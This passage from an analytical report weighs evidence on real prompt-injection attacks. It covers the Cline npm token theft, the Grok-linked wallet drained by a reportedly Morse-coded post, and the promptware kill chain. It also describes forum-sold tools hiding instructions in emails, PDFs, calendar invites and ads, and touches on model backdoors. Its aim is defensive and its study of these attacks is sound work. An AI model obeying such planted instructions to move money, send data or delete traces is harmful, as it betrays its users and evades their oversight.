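Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act. He made the flaw public on 9 February in *Clinejection* (2026), and Cline removed the AI helper within 30 minutes. The company then tried to replace its tokens but deleted the wrong one for npm. The npm page it used to check showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later.

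The attacker probably stole the token by prompt injection. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. The AI helper was gone by then, so the attacker must have exploited the flaw earlier, if at all, and kept the token. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened, and Rizwan describes the injection only as something an attacker could have done. But Rizwan also credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly jobs, where Khan's route would have led.

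*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* attributes the attack, with high confidence, to an unknown person using the GitHub name "glthub-actions". This person had found Khan's test code in a public repository before Khan published his findings. The name looks like an imitation of GitHub's own automated account, with an "l" in place of an "i". The paper describes this person as a bug hunter and says the release was probably another demonstration. The release was harmless, which supports that view, but the person never had permission to take Cline's token or publish under Cline's name.

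Cline compared the release with the previous version and found only the added installation command and a new version number. It found no sign that anyone had taken users' data. Rizwan says OpenClaw poses no security risk, but this slightly understates the risk because people usually give it wide access. Particle's *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The headline of grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* uses that figure for machines, though there may have been fewer machines than downloads.

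If the attacker got the tokens through injection, the case is at level 4, because the attacker could then publish software as Cline, and did. It would also be close to what many companies fear, which is that a stranger could write to their AI system and get access to their secrets.

GTG-50020's theft of an AI vendor's keys, which Anthropic reported in September, was similar and had a much clearer criminal motive. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word for it, whereas they can check much of Cline's account against public releases and code. If several of the group's attacks on other AI companies also worked, it would be at level 5.

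### The Grok wallet

On 4 May 2026, someone took 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. The wallet was created by Bankr, a service whose bot carries out transactions that people request in posts on X. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* quotes Bankr's developer as saying that Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. The wallet is controlled through the X account. Since Grok replies publicly to strangers, a stranger who could get it to post a transaction request could spend the money.

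The wallet also held a Bankr membership token, which seems to have given it wider transfer rights. ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* (2026) says the attacker sent the token to the wallet as a gift. CryptoSlate says only that the attacker identified the token in the wallet before the theft.

The attacker then posted a message for Grok, reportedly in Morse code with some clutter added. A filter for money-transfer requests would probably miss one written in dots and dashes, but a model can decode it. Grok treated the decoded message as a valid instruction, and Bankr sent the tokens to the attacker. The attacker didn't need a private key, the secret code that normally authorises a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet.

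The use of Morse code is less certain than the transfer, though it is the best-known detail of the case. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* reports that the attacker deleted the message before anyone could capture it, and that nobody has recovered the exact text. The article mentions Morse code only as one of several techniques from similar attacks.

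OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000, and the other accounts give figures in that range. According to ThreatCluster, the attacker returned 80% of the money after being identified and contacted. If the theft was $175,000, the remaining loss would be about $35,000.

This is the most straightforward level 4 case of the four. Without the prompt, the tokens would have stayed in the wallet. But the prompt worked only because Bankr accepted a chatbot's public posts as payment orders. Requiring a person to approve large transfers would probably have stopped the theft, even if Grok had been just as easy to manipulate. The attacker seems to have been an individual who returned most of the money, so the case is weak evidence of organised crime.

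### The claim about 90 organisations

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives a figure of more than 90 organisations in reference to the Nx attack. That figure is widely repeated as the number of organisations that fell victim to prompt injection in 2025.

In the full report, CrowdStrike, a large security company, says it responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious Nx code. It says the code was designed to make victims' own AI assistants generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike discusses the case under "AI-enhanced threats", alongside examples of criminals using models to write malware, and not in the part of the report on "threats to AI systems".

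CrowdStrike's shorter texts present the number differently. The executive summary gives it under the heading "AI has become a target", in a sentence about attackers who exploited AI tools "by injecting malicious prompts". The press release of 24 February gives it as an example of attackers "actively exploiting AI systems themselves". Neither sentence mentions Nx, but the executive summary describes the same theft of credentials and cryptocurrency through generated commands, so the 90 organisations are almost certainly the Nx customers.

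News outlets made a stronger claim. MeriTalk (2026) reported that attackers "exploited more than 90 organizations" by manipulating AI tools with malicious prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Crowdstrike 2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) described the technique as prompt injection. Someone who read only these articles could easily think that AI assistants at more than 90 organizations had followed instructions in a stranger's email.

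The figure of 90 covers CrowdStrike customers affected by one supply-chain attack. The malware may have used AI assistants at fewer of them. Its script first checked whether a computer had a suitable assistant, so some of the 90 may have had none, and some assistants may have refused. AI was mainly the attacker's tool in these cases, as CrowdStrike's classification in the full report implies.

The full report is also much more cautious about prompt injection than the claim suggests. It describes attackers "experimenting" with hidden text to interfere with AI security tools, and says these techniques "have not yet demonstrated consistent effectiveness at scale".

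CrowdStrike's main examples of threats to AI systems rely on conventional methods that do not require a model to follow hostile instructions. From April 2025, attackers exploited a code flaw in Langflow to steal credentials and install malware, including ransomware. Later that year, someone published an imitation of an MCP server for the email service Postmark. The imitation secretly forwarded users' emails to the attacker.

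CrowdStrike reported a larger case in August 2026. Stardust Chollima, the company's name for a group linked to North Korea, put a malicious package into 131 packages of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. The choice of target suggests an interest in AI developers or their credentials, but the method would also have worked against other popular software. Like the LiteLLM theft, this case is good evidence that serious attackers go after AI software, but it provides no evidence that they use prompt injection to do it.

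### What incident collections count

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, compiled 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They argue that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malware, which they call promptware, and divide such an attack into seven stages:

1. *Initial access:* the attacker gets hostile text into the material a model reads.
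2. *Privilege escalation:* the text gets the model past its restrictions, as a jailbreak does.
3. *Reconnaissance:* the model finds out what data and tools it can reach.
4. *Persistence:* the instructions survive in a memory or document and affect later sessions.
5. *Command and control:* the compromised system fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. *Lateral movement:* the attack spreads to other agents, users or programs.
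7. *Action on objective:* the system does what the attacker wanted, such as sending out data or money.

An attack can skip stages. The table groups the 36 entries by how many stages each one covered.

| Period | Entries | Two or three stages | Four or five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 15 |

By this count, 22 entries covered at least four stages. The paper's abstract gives "at least twenty-one", and its introduction gives at least fifteen, which matches the count for the last period alone.

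Judging by the sources that Brodt and colleagues cite, 35 of the 36 entries in the table are demonstrations by researchers or journalists. Twelve come from one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, and three from teams that included Ben Nassi, one of the paper's authors. The table therefore mostly shows that researchers have built longer attacks as AI products have gained more tools, memory and permissions, not that malicious attackers have become more capable.

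The remaining entry is Freysa, a public game in which players paid to try to talk an AI agent into releasing its prize money. In November 2024, the 482nd attempt succeeded, and the agent released about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real-world financial impact of promptware. The winner manipulated a working AI system and gained from it, but the game's makers had invited people to try. Under a strict definition of a hostile act, the table may contain no examples.

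Another entry in the table covers the Guardian's tests of ChatGPT's search tool, in which hidden text on a web page changed the answers. Brodt and colleagues add in their reference list that hidden text led to a documented theft of cryptocurrency. The entry records only the changed answers, so this report counts it as a test.

Outside the table, Brodt and colleagues also cite the loss of about 55 ether, worth around $100,000, from an AI trading agent called aixbt in March 2025. They use it as an example of financial harm from promptware. According to the headline of one news report they cite, someone scammed the agent into sending the money, and according to the headline of another, a hacker had gained unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard. If the hacker controlled the dashboard, this was mainly a conventional break-in, whatever command then moved the money.

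The table omits the Nx and Amazon Q incidents, both attempts by real attackers during the period it covers, but includes dozens of demonstrations. It is a useful catalogue of possible attacks but a poor basis for estimating how often real ones occur.

The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of harms involving AI, relies on news reports and articles, so it includes hostile acts. It lists the Cline attack as one incident with five reports. Counting reports instead of incidents would count the same attack five times. One of the five, Khan's article about the flaw, is research, although someone later seems to have used his work in an attack.

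The reports in such a database are also not always independent. The database's report on Nx repeats Snyk's account, so it isn't a second source for what the malware did. Its entry on the Grok wallet includes headlines with different figures for the theft, $150,000 and $200,000. The OECD's monitor has a separate entry for the same theft. Its AI-written summary presents the Morse code as established fact, although, if Live Bitcoin News is right, nobody has a copy of the message.

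## Why attackers might or might not bother, and what may go unseen

Researchers have published dozens of successful attacks on AI products, but only a handful of cases show a hostile stranger gaining something from one. Attackers may have had easier ways to steal money and secrets, in which case attacks should increase as access to more money and data makes agents better targets. Or some attacks may succeed without anyone noticing, and attacks may have increased already.

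### What a hidden instruction could earn

Google offered the first explanation in April 2026, when it published its search of the web for planted instructions. It argued that attackers weigh the effort of an attack against what they could gain, and that indirect prompt injection used to look "exotic and difficult". Even when an AI system tried to follow an attacker's instructions, it often couldn't carry them out reliably. Google expected this to change soon because newer systems can do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and because attackers have begun to automate their work with agents, which reduces the effort an attack takes.

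An invented example shows how these changes could affect a criminal's income. Suppose the criminal hides an instruction on a web page telling AI agents to make a payment. The expected gain is

G = V × a × p × s,

where V is the number of visits by agents, a is the share of those agents able to pay, p is the share of these that obey, and s is the sum each one pays. With 100,000 visits, 2% of agents able to pay, a success rate of 0.5% and $200 per payment, 2,000 agents could pay and ten do. The criminal gets $2,000. If 20% of agents could pay, 100 would do so and the criminal would get $20,000, with the same page and the same wording.

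Users raise a by letting more agents make payments and raise s by allowing larger payments. Training a model to ignore planted instructions or filtering them out lowers p. In this example, p would have to fall tenfold, to 0.05%, to offset the rise in a. A developer can also lower a by requiring a person to approve each payment, or lower s by capping what an agent may spend. These limits still help when an attacker finds wording that gets past the model.

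The terms also affect each other. The payment requested in the fake Python documentation described earlier was only $3, so ten payments would bring in $30. Ten payments of $5,000 would bring in $50,000, but fewer agents could pay that much and more owners would notice. The success rate is also an average. A rate of 0.5% could mean that one product in 200 always follows the malicious instructions and the rest never do, so a single update to that product could end the income.

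If the attack costs C to set up and run, it makes a profit only when

p > C / (V × a × s).

With costs of $1,000, the criminal needs a success rate above 0.25% to profit when 2% of agents can make payments, but only 0.025% when 20% can. The attack also has to earn more than other crimes that take the same effort. Someone who could earn $5,000 from ordinary phishing would have reason to switch for $20,000 but not for $2,000. A gradual increase in agents' permissions could therefore change criminals' behavior fairly suddenly.

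Agents' access to money seems likely to grow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, mentions a Google protocol for agent payments among the new standards for how agents communicate. But the model is a poor guide to spying, because an intelligence service that wants one ministry's emails doesn't need 100,000 visits and may accept costs that no thief would.

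### Why earlier attacks stayed mostly academic

Before language models became common, much of the research on attacking AI relied on *gradients*. Suppose a model classifies an image x, whose correct label is y, and L(x, y) measures the model's error. The gradient of L with respect to x shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the error. In a simple version of the attack, the attacker changes the image to

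x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

which moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. If ε is small enough, a person sees no difference, but the model may misread the image, as in the stop-sign case. To calculate the gradient directly, the attacker needs the model's internal settings. Without them, the attacker usually has to estimate it by sending the model many queries or use a similar model as a substitute.

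*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) reports that researchers wrote more than 2,300 papers on attacks of this and related kinds in about six years. It also cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) suggests that security staff had not made sophisticated attacks a priority because real attackers use simple tactics against systems built on machine learning, though negligence could also explain the lack of protection.

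Apruzzese and colleagues found no real incident in the AI Incident Database that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which used deep learning to classify websites. In July 2022 the detector had given uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

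This evidence covers only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would miss any page that fooled the detector completely. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise says there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions. But it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese, so it adds little independent support.

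*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* gives an economic explanation, as Google does. It argues that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that the research literature had mostly ignored cost. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 were about adversarial machine learning, and only three of those gave any cost in dollars. Researchers usually counted the queries an attack needed, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams had relied on their knowledge of phishing.

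Fooling a model may also not be enough. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer had to get past all of them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, similarly criticize research that studies models in isolation, when in practice they are parts of larger systems.

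Language models changed this calculation in three ways. An attacker can now write the attack in ordinary language, without knowing the model's internal settings. Products such as mailbox assistants routinely read text from strangers, so an attacker may only need to send an email. The reward can also be larger. An adversarial example usually only produced a wrong label, but an agent that follows a planted instruction can send data or money. People from industry told Apruzzese at a 2022 seminar that "Real attackers guess". Guessing is a reasonable way to start writing a prompt injection, though it may not be enough against the best-defended models.

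### Easier ways to break in

Criminals and states still have methods that work without prompt injection or related attacks. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, responded to nine significant incidents in 2025. According to its *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, seven began when attackers exploited software flaws, and two of these involved previously unknown flaws. Nine incidents is a small sample, but the pattern fits the thefts from AI companies, where intruders mostly used malicious code, known flaws and stolen keys.

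Broader statistics are less useful here. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, analysed nearly 4,900 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025, according to CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe*. In 77% of them, attackers flooded a website or service with traffic to make it unavailable. Hacktivists carried out most of these attacks, and most did little damage, according to ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*. Such attacks are easy to count because anyone can see when a website is down. Prompt injections are hard to see, which could partly explain a low number of recorded cases.

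The security company Proofpoint, which tracks criminal groups, thinks attackers have changed their routines less than many security leaders expected. Its *Notes from Underground* suggests that criminals lack a reason to switch while deceiving people still works so well. The researchers call this speculation, and it is hard to test without asking the criminals. But they also found signs that some criminals were preparing to switch.

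### Tools for sale on criminal forums

On 13 August 2026, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents. The research behind his article was Proofpoint's, which the trade press had already covered on 30 July (Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, gives a short account). Proofpoint had seen sellers on closed criminal forums advertise four kinds of tool, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month:

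- *Emails.* One tool adds white text on a white background, which the recipient can't see but an assistant may read.
- *PDF files.* A sample looks like an ordinary confidentiality agreement but contains an instruction to send spreadsheets to an outside address.
- *Calendar invitations.* The instruction appears as part of the meeting's agenda. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so an assistant could read it before the user has accepted.
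- *Web pages.* These include advertisements with instructions hidden in the text description of an image.

The advertisements could matter most for a criminal's income. A criminal who plants instructions on one page has to attract agents to it, but an advertisement can appear on popular sites that the criminal doesn't control, which would raise V in the earlier formula.

Proofpoint does not name the sellers or say how many people have bought the tools. It describes the methods as "still experimental" and doubts whether an agent would read the instruction in one PDF, because of where the instruction is in the file. VirusTotal's scanners found nothing wrong with that PDF, but it contained nothing malicious apart from the instruction. Proofpoint also does not describe any attack in which someone used the tools, so the advertisements alone do not meet level 2. They are evidence that sellers expect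 criminals to want this kind of attack.

Sellers on such forums also exaggerate. Sophos' *AI in the underground* lists tools that criminals marketed as using AI, but its researchers had not validated the sellers' claims. Rapid7, another security company, treats WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, as a case study in branding because the name stayed in use after its creator shut down the original tool in August 2023. These products use AI rather than attack it, but sellers of injection software have the same reasons to exaggerate.

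The price is low compared with the possible gain. In the invented example, a single $200 payment would cover more than a month's subscription. But anyone can write a hidden sentence, so the buyer mainly gets help with formatting and delivery. Finding wording that works on a well-defended product is harder, and Proofpoint does not show that any seller has done it.

### What the records would show

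Suppose the mailbox assistant reads a stranger's email and follows a hidden instruction to forward three invoices. To work out what happened, an investigator would ideally have four records:

1. the employee's request, which was for a summary of the morning's mail;
2. the complete text the model received, including the hidden line;
3. the model's output;
4. each command sent to a tool, with its inputs and result.

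Comparing the first record with the fourth shows that the assistant did something nobody had asked for, and the second record shows why. If the company has kept only the fourth, it sees that an assistant with permission to send email sent some invoices, which staff may do every day. There is no malware, stolen password or failed login to find.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. Some companies will be reluctant to store that much confidential text. He also suggests watching for failed tool calls, which works best while an attacker is still refining the method. An attacker who has practised on a separate account may produce no failed calls in the victim's system. Attackers can also have the assistant delete traces of the attack. One of the calendar invitations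 that Proofpoint examined contained instructions for the assistant to upload financial data and then delete the prompt.

Usually no single organisation has all the evidence about an attack. An email security company can see the hidden line but not what the recipient's assistant did with it, which is why so many of its findings stop at level 2. The AI provider may have the text and the model's output, but it can't easily tell whether the user wanted the invoices sent. The company that runs the assistant can ask the user, but it may not have kept the text. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI risks in general: companies share limited information with each other, which makes it hard to tell which risks are most likely.

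The known successful attacks left unusual traces. The transfer from the Grok wallet and the unauthorised release of Cline were public, and Anthropic reported that a gang using Anthropic's own model had stolen from an AI vendor. An attacker who quietly took documents through a private company's AI assistant might leave no such traces.

There is a limit to how much this can explain. Suppose N attacks of one kind succeed, and each independently has a probability d of becoming public. The chance that all of them stay hidden is

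(1 − d)^N.

If the discovery rate d is 5%, an invented figure, there is a 5% chance that 58 successful attacks would all go unreported. With 1,000 successful attacks, about 50 should become public, and the chance that none would is practically zero. A low discovery rate could therefore hide dozens of successes much more easily than thousands. But attacks may not be discovered independently of each other. If every victim uses the same product and none keeps the necessary records, the method could stay hidden for a long time however often it works.

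How likely an attack is to be discovered also depends on what the attacker wants. People tend to notice missing money, and a gang that demands a ransom has to tell the victim about the theft. The shortage of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that injection has not become a common way to steal money, probably mostly because attackers have easier methods. It is weaker evidence about spying, since spies try to go unnoticed. A state service could have read documents through someone's AI assistant for months without any public sign.

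The hardest attack to detect might be one on the model's development, which Bengio and colleagues call tampering. An attacker could insert a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only under certain conditions, or train the model to follow a hidden objective. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. Some argue that more capable models could conceal such objectives better, while others think ordinary security measures will be enough to prevent tampering.

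Formal reporting may help a little. AI developers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for AI, which commits them to record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The code probably wouldn't cover a company that only uses an assistant and loses three invoices through it.

### Who gains from a larger or smaller threat

Most of the public evidence comes from companies that gain or lose business depending on how serious the threat appears. Security companies sell protection, so they have reason to publish frightening examples and little reason to report a search that found almost nothing. Proofpoint, which sells defences against email attacks, says criminals are moving towards injection. But it admits that it has not seen hidden text used regularly or at large scale, which makes the rest of its account more credible.

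AI providers need customers to trust their products with email and documents. Google, for example, describes the defences in its Workspace applications as "ever-improving" and says its testing lets it respond ahead of attackers. A provider that finds a successful attack on a customer also has legal and commercial reasons not to disclose it. Such silence matters more than a vendor's exaggeration, because outsiders can examine a sample that a vendor publishes, but not a log they don't know about.

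These interests sometimes conflict. Google, which sells both security services and AI, reported a rise in malicious text on the web but called most of it crude. Anthropic reported the theft from the AI vendor even though the thieves had been using Claude. A company can also benefit from disclosing an attack it claims to have stopped.

News reports can exaggerate what researchers found. AI News' *Google warns malicious web pages poisoning AI agents* (2026) said that public web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed this to Google's researchers. The researchers had found text intended to manipulate AI systems, but they reported no hijacked company agents. SecurityWeek more accurately described the same research as a search for attempts.

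### Official judgements

Government bodies have less to sell, but their statements also need careful reading, because some describe attacks that have happened, others what attackers could do, and others are forecasts. The two ENISA entries in the table come from its summary of the incident analysis and from a July paper on advanced AI and cybersecurity, in which ENISA (2026) lists concerns its stakeholders had raised.

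| Source | Date | Exact wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | October 2025 | Denial-of-service attacks "accounted for 77% of reported incidents" | Past attacks of all kinds |
| David C, for the National Cyber Security Centre | 8 December 2025 | "Prompt injection attacks are regularly reported in systems that use generative AI" | The present |
| The same article | 8 December 2025 | "a similar wave of breaches may follow" | A conditional forecast |
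| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | "AI systems can also be the target of attacks" | What attackers can do |
| The same report, on tampering | February 2026 | "The feasibility of tampering in practice has not been established" | The present state of the evidence |
| ENISA | July 2026 | "attackers will have access to exploits before fixes are released" | A forecast about software flaws |

David C's first statement comes closest to a claim that prompt injection is already happening, but he doesn't identify the attackers behind the "regularly reported" injections. Researchers also report injections regularly, and he gives no count of criminal cases. He forecasts that breaches like those once caused by SQL injection may recur if developers build AI into their products without planning for prompt injection.

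Bengio and colleagues are more definite about AI as a tool for attackers than as a target. They say more evidence has emerged of attackers using AI in real cyberattacks, and they cite several companies' reports. For attacks on AI itself, they explain the methods and the possible damage but don't say how many real cases there have been. They also write that the success rate of attacks on safeguards "has been falling, but remains relatively high", but this is a judgement about how well the safeguards work and doesn't show how often criminals try to break them.

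ENISA's July statement has even less to do with attacks on AI. It concerns the possibility that attackers will be able to exploit a flaw in any kind of software before its maker has released a fix. Someone who cites it as an official warning about prompt injection has confused attacks that use AI with attacks on AI.

Google and Proofpoint both expect more injection attacks in the "near future", but neither gives a date or a number, so their forecasts are hard to prove wrong. It would be more useful to forecast something outsiders can count, such as thefts in which investigators have recovered both the planted text and a record of the agent following it.
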